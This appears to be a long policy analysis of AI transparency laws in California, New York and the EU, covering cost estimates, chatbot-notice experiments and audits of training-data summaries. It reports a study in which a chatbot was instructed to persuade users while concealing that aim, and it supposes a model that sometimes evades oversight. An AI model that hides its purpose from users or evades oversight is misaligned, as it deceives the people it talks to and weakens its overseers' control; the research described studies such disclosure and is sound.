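The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied why workplace discrimination persists decades after US civil rights law banned it. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman describes how employers respond to a vague legal duty with policies, offices and training programs that look like compliance. Lawyers and personnel managers spread these practices from company to company until they seem normal, and eventually judges accept them as evidence that an employer obeyed the law. Hetzler's review of the book, also titled *Working Law*, quotes Edelman's verdict that many diversity programs are "little more than cosmetic compliance".

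Frontier duties look vulnerable to this. SB 53 sets no standard for a good risk summary, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a framework works. The companies also designed the documents before the law required them. If a court has to decide whether a framework is adequate, it may well compare it with what other developers publish, and the industry would then have written its own standard. The phrase "high-level summary" in AB 2013 creates the same risk. Chatbot notices are less vulnerable because compliance depends on whether the notice appeared on the screen.

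Symbolic programs can still do some good. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on the book, argues that turning legal duties into management practice is not always harmful. For example, a safety team hired mainly to write a company's framework might turn out to have enough standing to delay a release. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves open which conditions make symbolic structures effective. New York's rulemaking power could be one such condition, because it lets officials define adequate disclosure before companies set the standard through habit.

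### Three gaps in AI data transparency

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied much of this research to training-data rules and identified three gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and the information it requires. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular book needs a way to search the training data. AB 2013 requires developers to state only whether their datasets include copyrighted material, and no current law lets the novelist search them. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know whether the data are representative of a population needs a large random sample or the full dataset.

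The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what they do disclose, including whether it is true. Shen and colleagues warn that nutrition labels, which advocates often cite as a model for AI, have this problem. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators stopped random checks. Between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and the state would probably have to use a general consumer law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An honest summary could also help a copyright owner sue for far more, so a developer may decide that it would risk less money by being vague.

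Even accurate disclosures can leave an impact gap if they don't change what anyone does. If every good model trains on much the same scraped web pages, a user who objects has no good alternative. Companies may also respond unhelpfully. When US food makers had to label sesame as an allergen, more of them began listing it as an ingredient because they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting. Shen and colleagues recommend standard formats and disclosures designed for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for the public.

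Their analysis covers only training data, but the same gaps can be used to assess frontier duties. The specification gap is probably as wide under SB 53, because a reader who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon needs to see how the developer tested it, and the law requires only summaries. The EU model report narrows this gap for the AI Office. SB 53's enforcement provisions are stronger than AB 2013's, although California officials still have no routine way to check a test result. The impact gap may be smaller too, since a business customer can switch developers or demand more evidence, but SB 53 gives officials no power to block a release because of what a developer discloses.

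### The argument that reuse is cheap

The case for template reuse as a way to make frontier transparency cheaper has four premises, and each is open to challenge.

1. **Large developers already write model cards, system cards and frameworks.** This is true of the major companies, but a newcomer may have none of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that disclosure costs are largely fixed, which favors big firms. California reduces this problem by asking less of smaller developers.
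2. **Those documents contain what frontier laws require.** A system card with serious safety tests might. Consumer documents don't, because they contain nothing about catastrophic risk.
3. **Preparing the documents is a large part of the cost.** For risk summaries, the testing may cost much more than the writing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that costs can be especially high when nobody has collected the information before. If so, reuse saves money mainly on the part that was already cheap.
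4. **Cheaper duties lead to more transparency.** The modest state bills did pass while more demanding ones failed. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that lawmakers who have required disclosure will consider the job done and avoid harder measures. The evidence here is mixed, since California dropped its audit requirement while Illinois later added one to much the same template.

The fourth premise matters most for policy. It is also the hardest to test, because a state that passed an undemanding disclosure law might otherwise have passed a stricter law or none.

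### The argument that reuse leads to box-ticking

The opposing argument also has four premises.

1. **Borrowed forms have fields that a generic sentence can fill.** Many do, but lawmakers can write vague fields without borrowing anything. Both Shen and colleagues and Fung and colleagues favor standardized disclosure, which makes companies easier to compare. The EU model report, with its random samples, is a standard form that resists boilerplate.
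2. **Developers will write as little as the fields allow.** Fung and colleagues observe that organizations naturally play down the risks they create. They also find that some companies support disclosure to gain an edge over competitors or head off stricter rules. Frontier developers published long system cards before any law required them, which is hard to explain if they always prefer to write less.
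3. **Nobody will catch or punish an empty answer.** Expert readers can notice that a developer has dropped a test or repeated last year's paragraph. Proving that a statement is false is much harder, because the evidence usually sits inside the company. Competitors sometimes do this work in the food industry, where the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims. SB 53 gives rival labs no similar right to sue for its penalties.
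4. **A completed form persuades people that someone has dealt with the risk.** Edelman's account of judges and diversity programs supports this. But employment law covers a vast number of employers, whereas a regulator with a handful of frontier developers to watch could examine each one closely.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that reuse made the disclosures worse. Developers might have written equally empty summaries on a form designed from scratch, and nobody can observe what they would have published if SB 53 had no model-card clause. New York may offer a partial comparison from 2027, because its law has the same clause but stricter wording on frameworks.

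### Four predictions

Published documents and enforcement records can test several of these ideas:

1. **Risk summaries will repeat themselves.** If developers are ticking boxes, their summaries for successive models will share most of their wording even when the models' abilities differ. New results for each model, especially unflattering ones, would count against this.
2. **Specific fields will draw out more than open ones.** The same developer should reveal more about the same model in the EU training-data template than under AB 2013. If both summaries are equally vague, fear of lawsuits probably matters more than the design of the form.
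3. **Enforcement will mostly concern missing documents.** An official can see from a website that a framework is missing but needs inside evidence to prove that one is false. Penalties for false statements about safety tests would refute this, particularly if officials found the evidence themselves.
4. **Expert readers will get documents corrected.** If regulators, researchers and rival labs really do differ from inattentive consumers, they should find errors and omissions, and developers should respond with corrections or new tests. If problems come out only through leaks or after incidents, expertise is probably of little use without access to the evidence.

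## What compliance costs and what reuse saves

Whether template reuse makes frontier transparency cheaper depends on what developers spend on compliance. The official cost estimates for California's laws cover only state spending. They indicate how much work legislators expected the laws to create for officials, but a low state figure is weak evidence of what a company would spend.

### What the official figures count

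In August 2025, the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee reported that the state's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys and analysts. These staff would have joined the department's Consumer Protection Section, so California planned to have a consumer office enforce its catastrophic-risk law. The committee also listed $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Total cost figures for the bill should exclude that amount because it has nothing to do with disclosure.

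These figures are for the July 2025 draft, which would have sent the attorney general incident reports and, from 2030, summaries of independent audits. The final bill requires no audits and sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The Senate's floor analysis of the final bill repeats the old figures and gives no estimate for that office.

The Assembly privacy committee's 2024 analysis labels AB 2013, the training-data law, "nonfiscal", and the Senate Judiciary Committee also marked it as having no fiscal effect. This is probably because the law gives no agency the job of collecting or checking the summaries. That saves the state money, but companies still have to write the summaries.

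New York charges large frontier developers pro rata shares of "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the RAISE Act, according to the State Senate's text. Companies can't reduce this charge by reusing templates, because it will depend on how much the new office spends and how many companies share the cost. If the office cost $2 million a year, as California's Department of Justice expected for its own work, and five companies split that equally, each would pay $400,000.

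Supporters and opponents of the California bills also disagreed about the burden on companies, but mostly gave no numbers. According to the Senate analysis, the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, wrote with allied groups that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" and that smaller companies would face no burden. The second claim isn't quite true of the final law, which requires a basic transparency report from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. On AB 2013, the trade group Chamber of Progress told the Senate Judiciary Committee that describing training data could reveal important business strategies. That harm would come more from lost secrets than from staff time, which makes it especially hard to estimate.

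None of these documents measures a developer's compliance costs or the savings from reusing a form, so the argument that reuse is cheap must rest on which costs a form can reduce.

### A worked example

A developer's compliance cost has four parts. Drafting means writing the documents and keeping them up to date. Legal review means having lawyers check them against each statute. Producing evidence means running evaluations, hiring outside testers and doing security work, such as protecting model weights from theft. Exposure to penalties is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.

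Suppose, for illustration, that complying with SB 53 for one release costs a large developer $1 million if it has no earlier work to reuse. It spends $100,000 on drafting, $100,000 on legal review and $750,000 on evidence. The remaining $50,000 is its expected penalty, from a 5% chance of paying California's maximum of $1 million.

Now suppose the developer reuses its model card, which cuts drafting by 60% and legal review by 40% but doesn't affect evidence or penalties. The saving is:

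0.6 × $100,000 + 0.4 × $100,000 = $100,000

Reuse would save the developer 10% of the total. The assumed cuts are probably too high, since existing forms cover most of the report's short general fields but none of its four risk fields. Even if reuse eliminated drafting and legal review, the developer would save only 20%.

The result changes a lot with the cost of evidence:

| Case | Cost without reuse | Saving | Share saved |
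|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 10% |
| Extensive testing, with evidence costing $4.75 million | $5,000,000 | $100,000 | 2% |
| Very little testing, with evidence costing $50,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | 33% |
| The developer would have done all the testing without the law | $250,000 | $100,000 | 40% |
| The developer can also reuse 80% of its evidence | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | 70% |

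With these assumptions, reusing forms saves at least a quarter of the total compliance cost only if drafting and legal review make up at least half of it. Their share might be that high because a careful developer already runs every test, so the law adds only paperwork, or because a developer barely tests at all, which SB 53 doesn't clearly prevent. A large percentage saving could therefore be a sign of good existing practice or of box-ticking.

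If the sponsors of SB 53 were right about what companies already do, the "would have done all the testing" case best fits the major developers. In that case, the law is cheap even without reuse, at $250,000 per release in this example. The extra $100,000 is small for a company that trains models costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

Reusing evidence, such as the test results in an EU model report, saves the most. This isn't template reuse in the sense used here, because the evidence comes from another frontier duty rather than a consumer form.

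Reuse could also increase the expected penalty. If a developer copies the statement that its previous model stayed below every threshold, but the new model reaches one, the statement may be materially misleading. In the example, a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a $1 million penalty would cancel the whole saving, as would an increase of just over three points for a repeat violation in New York, where the maximum is $3 million. But wording that lawyers have already checked might reduce the risk of an accidental violation. Penalties are unlikely to be the main factor in the decision, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer.

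### Law-firm templates and copied statutes

Forms for complying with a new law spread quickly. In November 2025, about seven weeks before AB 2013 came into force, the law firm Weil published *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), which contains a questionnaire and a fill-in disclosure template. The questionnaire helps a company work out whether the law covers it, whether an exemption applies and what it needs to disclose. The template has thirteen rows for each dataset or group of datasets. Four of the rows, including those on copyrighted data and personal information, need only a yes or no.

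Companies with many datasets can group them by shared characteristics instead of filling in a column for each one. Weil also provides most of the sentence explaining how a dataset serves the system's purpose, and says the explanation can be fairly general. One of its examples is that pictures of trees will help a system meant to identify objects in nature.

A small company that fine-tunes someone else's model could probably complete this in a few hours, especially as Weil advises it to describe only the training data it used itself. That reduces drafting and legal review. But a photographer couldn't learn from the statement about trees whose pictures the company used. Weil suggests that companies consider adding context when a dataset contains protected works, such as how they secured the rights, but they can choose not to.

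Among frontier laws, the equivalent saving comes from New York copying California. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) tells developers to reuse their compliance procedures for California's SB 53 to comply with New York's RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster says more cautiously that the closer alignment could ease "some multistate compliance challenges".

New York had reasons for using similar forms besides saving companies money. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul said the amendments would require frameworks with "standardized criteria to promote transparency". The New York State Senate likewise found that some developers' voluntary disclosures were not consistent or sufficient. A shared form makes a developer's omissions easier to spot, provided it requires information worth comparing.

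In these examples, forms are reused across companies under AB 2013 and across states under frontier laws, but no consumer form serves as a frontier disclosure. A developer that already has frontier documents may still choose to write a new one, as Anthropic did when it published a separate compliance document for SB 53.

### What developers still have to do twice

A developer can write one framework for California and New York, if it is detailed enough for New York's stricter wording, and one transparency report. Its dealings with the two regulators are harder to combine:

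| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of critical safety incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Statement of owners and contacts | None | Before developing or operating a model, then at least every two years |
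| Anonymous internal channel for safety staff | Required of large developers | Not required |
| Maximum penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |

Incident reports can require different amounts of work even when the forms are identical. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. But New York gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their procedures can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time. This requires people who can investigate at short notice, which costs much more than filling in the form.

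According to CSIS, Illinois generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, while the EU Code of Practice gives them two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and someone dies as a result. The developer might have to report to New York within three days, to the EU within five and to California within 15. It would probably write one early report and amend it as it learned more, which both California and New York allow.

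New York's disclosure statement requires new work, but it isn't difficult. A privately held developer must name three contacts and list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. Oddly, the New York State Senate made this statement, rather than the safety framework, a condition of developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The daily fine of $1,000 is small compared with the other penalties, and would take nearly three years to reach the maximum for a first failure to publish a framework.

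New York's rulemaking power could also make the two states' requirements diverge, since California's agency has no such broad power, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. New York could, for example, require more information after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. With each new rule, a developer's California documents would cover less of what New York requires.

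Some ways of saving money on these filings would also reduce what regulators learn. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that large developers consider negotiating with New York to send summaries of internal-use risk less often than every three months. That might be sensible for a company whose models rarely change, but if a company improves its models every few weeks, the regulator could read about a risk months after the company starts using the model.

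### Do familiar duties pass because they demand little?

Reusing a template may do more to help laws pass than to save companies money. The state bills that passed were those closest to industry practice, and CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". After California enacted this modest version, New York's law and a pending Massachusetts bill quickly moved toward it. Part of a June 2026 discussion draft in Congress follows the same outline.

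A duty is easier to defend when legislators can point to companies that already do what the bill requires. A developer with a framework on its website would find it hard to argue that publishing one is impossible. The Assembly privacy committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and noted that Anthropic, which would have to comply with the bill, supported it.

The objection is that such laws pass because they change so little. CSIS itself calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator". New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. The earlier bans on releasing the riskiest models are gone too, so developers decide whether to release them. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled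 this decision and that another company might have released the model.

The record doesn't show that light requirements were necessary. The Assembly privacy committee approved SB 53 by 10 votes to 0 before legislators weakened it with amendments meant to address the opposition's concerns. The committee still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opponents of the final bill, though it cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. But a committee vote is much easier to win than a governor's signature, and Newsom had vetoed the more demanding SB 1047 a year earlier.

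Cost alone doesn't explain which provisions survived either. CSIS says that researchers widely regard whistleblower protections as effective and cheap, but New York removed them from the RAISE Act, while California kept them in its own law.

There are also too few cases to tell whether these laws passed because they were familiar or because they were weak. The California, New York and Illinois laws share much of their text, so they are closer to one success for the modest approach that spread than to three separate ones. The outside-evaluation requirement in Illinois shows that reuse doesn't have to make a law weak. But reuse probably makes a weak law easier to copy, as happened when New York replaced its stricter bill.

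## What experiments show about chatbot notices

Chatbot notices are easy to test, because researchers can show one to some people and not to others, then compare what the two groups do. The measured effects range from a steep drop in sales to no detectable change, depending largely on what people are deciding when they see the notice.

### Purchases and trust

The largest effect comes from an early field experiment, *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchase rates by about 80%. These customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.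 The effect was weaker if the disclosure came late in the call or the customer had used AI before. Many more people have used AI since then, so the effect is probably smaller today.

A newer trial found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied automated calls to 11,000 truck drivers from YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the chatbot identified itself at the start. Adding interjections and filler words to make the chatbot sound more human raised the response rate by 5.6% and the length of conversations by about 25%, and it still improved results when the chatbot disclosed its identity. A company could therefore obey a notice rule and regain some of the lost trust by making its chatbot sound more human. But these were routine business calls, and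 people seeking advice or companionship may react differently.

People in both trials acted on a notice, but neither trial showed that the notice left anyone better off. In the 2019 experiment, the undisclosed chatbots sold as well as good salespeople, so some customers who saw the notice may have turned down an offer they would have liked.

Labels on AI-written text can affect shoppers' interest and their purchases differently. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues varied the summaries of customer reviews that 152,634 people saw on an Asian car-sales website between November 2024 and August 2025. Adding an "AI-generated" label to a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses raised the share of viewings that led to a dealer appointment from about 2.5% to 3%, but purchases fell from 70 to 38. Choi and colleagues think shoppers trusted an AI to have read all the reviews,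 so they took both the praise and the criticism more seriously, and the criticism mattered more once they had to commit about $62,000. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few purchases, and the label was on a piece of text, not a chatbot.

Where people aren't buying anything, disclosure tends to lower their opinion of the content slightly. Patients in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* were 0.09 points less satisfied, on a five-point scale, with replies that carried an AI disclosure than with replies that didn't. Most were satisfied either way (78% against 81%). In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels lowered the perceived accuracy of content about public policy by 0.163 points, also on a five-point scale, and had limited other effects. In *From AI labels to trust*,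 labels made viewers see AI-generated videos as less authentic but didn't directly change their trust in the videos or their intention to share them. These studies measured ratings and intentions, which are weaker evidence than what people did on the phone or at the dealership.

### Persuasion

Political persuasion is a harder test for notices, since users might want to discount an argument once they learn that a machine produced it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and didn't name an author to the rest. The messages raised support by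 an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, yet support rose about as much in the AI-label group as in the group without a label. The AI label also didn't significantly change how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

The word "expert" may have made the AI seem more credible, and Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people have firm views on. Their sample may also have been too small to detect an effect of a point or two.

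Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, came closer to testing the notice that Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires. In the week before Article 50 began to apply, they had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone used the same bot, which was instructed to persuade people with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade them. A third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The rest saw the label on a card that also quoted the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

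| Disclosure | Average shift toward the bot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

After statistical adjustment, the difference between the first two groups was 0.06 points. The margin of error allows for a reduction of about 2 points, so the label removed at most roughly a sixth of the bot's influence. People hadn't overlooked it, since 97.8% of those who saw only the label recalled it afterward. But at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, including the group that saw no label, where almost 30% falsely remembered seeing one.

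Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because people already knew what it disclosed, whereas the instructions gave them new information. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because only 31% of the people who saw no label in the American experiment guessed that an AI had written the message. The label was therefore new information for many readers, yet it made no difference. Perhaps people find a factual argument about as convincing whoever makes it, but care more about who is speaking when they decide whether to stay on a sales call. Learning that an AI was instructed to hide its purpose gives them a reason to doubt the argument itself.

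The halved effect has its own limits. Participants had to exchange at least two messages with the bot, whereas real users could leave or ignore the disclosure. The disclosure's effect may also fade as people get used to it. The card revealed the bot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal both, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The disclosure was also true, because the card quoted the bot's real instructions. A real campaign could publish a misleading version, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and auditable.

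Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labeling AI-generated images made participants less likely to believe the false claims those images illustrated. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabeled, human-made images, and more skeptical of true claims illustrated with labeled ones. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes that studies have also found that people are confused about what the labels mean. Users still generally value the labels, and there is a case for telling people they are talking to a machine whether or not it changes what they do.

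### Reminders on companion chatbots

New York requires companion chatbots to repeat their notice every three hours, based on a theory about attachment. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores said that people know the chatbot is an AI, but "you start to treat it like it is a human", and a reminder interrupts that process. Someone who chats for half an hour every evening would see the notice at the start of each conversation but never the three-hour reminder.

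In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo challenged the theory that reminders weaken people's attachment to chatbots. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their case. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companion isn't human, and form strong attachments anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond. It could also distress someone who feels they have nobody else. In the most extreme case, they warn, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a person who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. Interviewed for *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo called for research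 on how to word reminders and when to send them.

This argument draws on related research, not a trial of reminders, and some evidence points the other way. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language. Participants revealed more to the one introduced as human. If people confide less in something they know is a machine, reminders might reduce attachment. But the sample is very small, and an introduction at a first meeting is quite unlike a reminder in the sixth month of a relationship.

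The larger trials on emotional reliance varied the chatbot's design but did not vary notices. In randomized trials with about 3,500 people, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking models produced growing signs of attachment, especially in moderate versions, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and varied the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation. They detected no significant effect of either on loneliness or emotional dependence. So some design choices seem to matter and others may not, and a law that requires only a notice leaves all of them to the company.

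Experts still disagree about whether to use reminders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of possible safeguards, suggests having chatbots periodically break character to tell users they are talking to an AI. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which boilerplate disclaimers often had little effect. A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning adult users to no reminders, reminders every three hours, or reminders that pause during distressing conversations, then tracking their dependence and mood for several months. No such trial appears to have been published as of December 2026, though New York has enforced its rule for about a year.

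### Harm to people who never use the model

If a chatbot notice protects people, it does so by changing one user's choice at the moment of use. The user hangs up, or gives less weight to an argument, and avoids a harm that would have fallen mainly on them. Catastrophic harm can rarely be prevented this way. If someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, the victims may never have heard of the model. The only user whose choice matters is the attacker, who won't be deterred by a disclosure and might find a frank one useful. Even if every other customer read the transparency report and cancelled, the attacker would still have access. On this argument, a frontier disclosure can prevent a catastrophe only by reaching someone with power over what the developer does.

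Business customers are a borderline case. A bank's own AI agents might harm outsiders, and the bank can avoid some of that harm by reading a system card before it buys a model. If the card shows that the model sometimes evades oversight, the bank could choose another model or give its agents fewer permissions, which might prevent a cyberattack on somebody else. So the claim that no user's choice can avert a catastrophe is too strong. It still holds when the danger comes from another customer or from thieves who steal the model's weights. A bank could help there only by using its contract to press the developer for changes such as better security, and it has little reason to do so because it would bear little of the damage.

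An insurer has more influence, since it can charge the developer more or refuse to cover it. Suppose a policy pays out up to $100 million, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident that causes $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $100,000. If the insurer concludes from a model report that new safeguards have halved the chance, its expected payments fall by $50,000, while the expected damage falls by $500,000. A discount of up to $50,000 would give the developer a reason to improve its safeguards, but it would be at most a tenth of the reduction in expected damage. The insurer could also exclude catastrophes from the policy, which would leave it with no financial reason to read the part of the report about them.

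Disclosure might also work by changing which policies readers support. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the bot's instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, while the AI label alone had no such effect. A frontier safety document that revealed an alarming test result could similarly build support for stricter rules, but this would take much longer than a consumer's decision to end a call with a bot.

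This finding about penalties suggests what frontier documents should contain, though at most by analogy. An expert learns about as much from "We assessed the model for biological risks" as a chatbot user in 2026 learns from "you are talking to an AI." Test results and the conditions that would stop a release are more like the bot's instructions, because a reader couldn't have guessed them. But none of these experiments used a safety framework or a transparency report, and their participants were shoppers, patients, truck drivers and survey-takers. Regulators and underwriters might learn from a document that these people would ignore, or they might dismiss a generic one faster.

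Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving underwriters or corporate buyers two versions of the same system card, one with a generic risk summary and one with specific results, and seeing whether the terms they offer the developer change. If the terms were the same, the cheaper, generic summary would not have hurt these readers, but only because they weren't using the risk summary anyway.

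## How developers have filled in training-data summaries

Several developers have now written training-data summaries under both AB 2013 and the stricter EU template, so comparing the two sets can show whether specific fields elicit more information than open-ended ones.

The EU template led developers to disclose several facts that were missing from the California postings, but the largest labs gave almost no information in its most demanding fields.

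### Audits of the EU summaries

The AI Office couldn't enforce the EU duty in its first year, and several large developers initially relied on documents they already had. In the opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models in the EU with only a brief passage about training data in a model card or technical document. OpenAI's was a single sentence in the GPT-5 system card. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice. Open Future suspected that they were delaying until enforcement began.

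In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for every summary they could find, using search engines, model repositories and companies' legal pages. They found four labeled summaries:

- SmolLM3, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face
- Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative
- Bielik, from a Polish open project
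- Bria 3.2, from Bria AI

They also assessed a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template, though Microsoft had not labeled it as an AI Act document. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

To grade the summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues split the six-page template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives contact details and whether those details lead to more than a generic address. An evaluator scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, according to *Methodology*, a page on the website of the Dublin research group AI Accountability Lab. A developer that answers a question with a weight of 1 but not one with a weight of 25 earns 1 point out of a possible 26.

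The weighted scores produce two percentages. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measures whether readers can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it. Questions that don't apply don't count, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no points for leaving those details blank. A score of 95% earns an A+, 60% a C+, and anything under 25% an F.

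Apertus did best in January, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers chose the weights themselves and had not yet tested them with rightsholders or regulators. One evaluator scored each summary and a second checked the result, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people score independently. The researchers also assumed that an entry was correct unless something else in the summary contradicted it, so a developer could earn an A+ for a false summary if it was complete and well organized.

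By August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began, the same team had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 more were missing. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of the summaries about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The researchers concluded that most providers were "trying to box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". The grades show that the answers were thin, but they don't establish the providers' motives.

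As of December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab has graded, and 46 models that the lab believes should have a summary but don't. The numbers of published and missing summaries have both roughly doubled since August, and the missing share has barely changed, from 34% to 37%. The jump from four summaries in January to 39 in August suggests that approaching fines led to more summaries than the original deadline did, though enforcement is still too new to show whether it will improve what developers write.

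The December grades differ sharply between small open projects and the frontier labs:

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Summaries judged missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
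| Anthropic | 8 | C+ once, otherwise C | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

Some of this gap reflects how developers got their data. Bria reported training only on licensed material, for which the template requires very little detail. The January scorecards for SmolLM3 and Apertus mark most of the questions about scraping as not applicable, so those developers had no list of scraped websites to withhold. Bielik's developers had to answer those questions and scored only 51% for usefulness in that part. A frontier lab that crawls much of the web has far more to disclose, and more people might sue it.

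But size and commercial pressure don't fully explain the low grades. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models earned a B for transparency, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 model still has the worst grades on the list.

The count of missing summaries is also open to dispute. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab acknowledges that OpenAI may not need a second summary if Sol is based on Luna, but the lab plans to treat such models separately because both are so capable. Google's high count may partly reflect its habit of covering a whole model family with one document.

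### Recurring faults in the EU summaries

The August audit found many of the same problems across companies, and the summaries published by OpenAI and Anthropic show what they look like in practice:

- **Unnamed websites.** In August, no provider had named any of the domains it scraped, although the template requires a list of the largest. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) instead lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources". In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the answer includes the information that some addresses end in .com, .org and .net.
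- **Datasets without versions.** Both companies name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its many versions they used. A publisher therefore can't check whether its pages were in the archive at the time.
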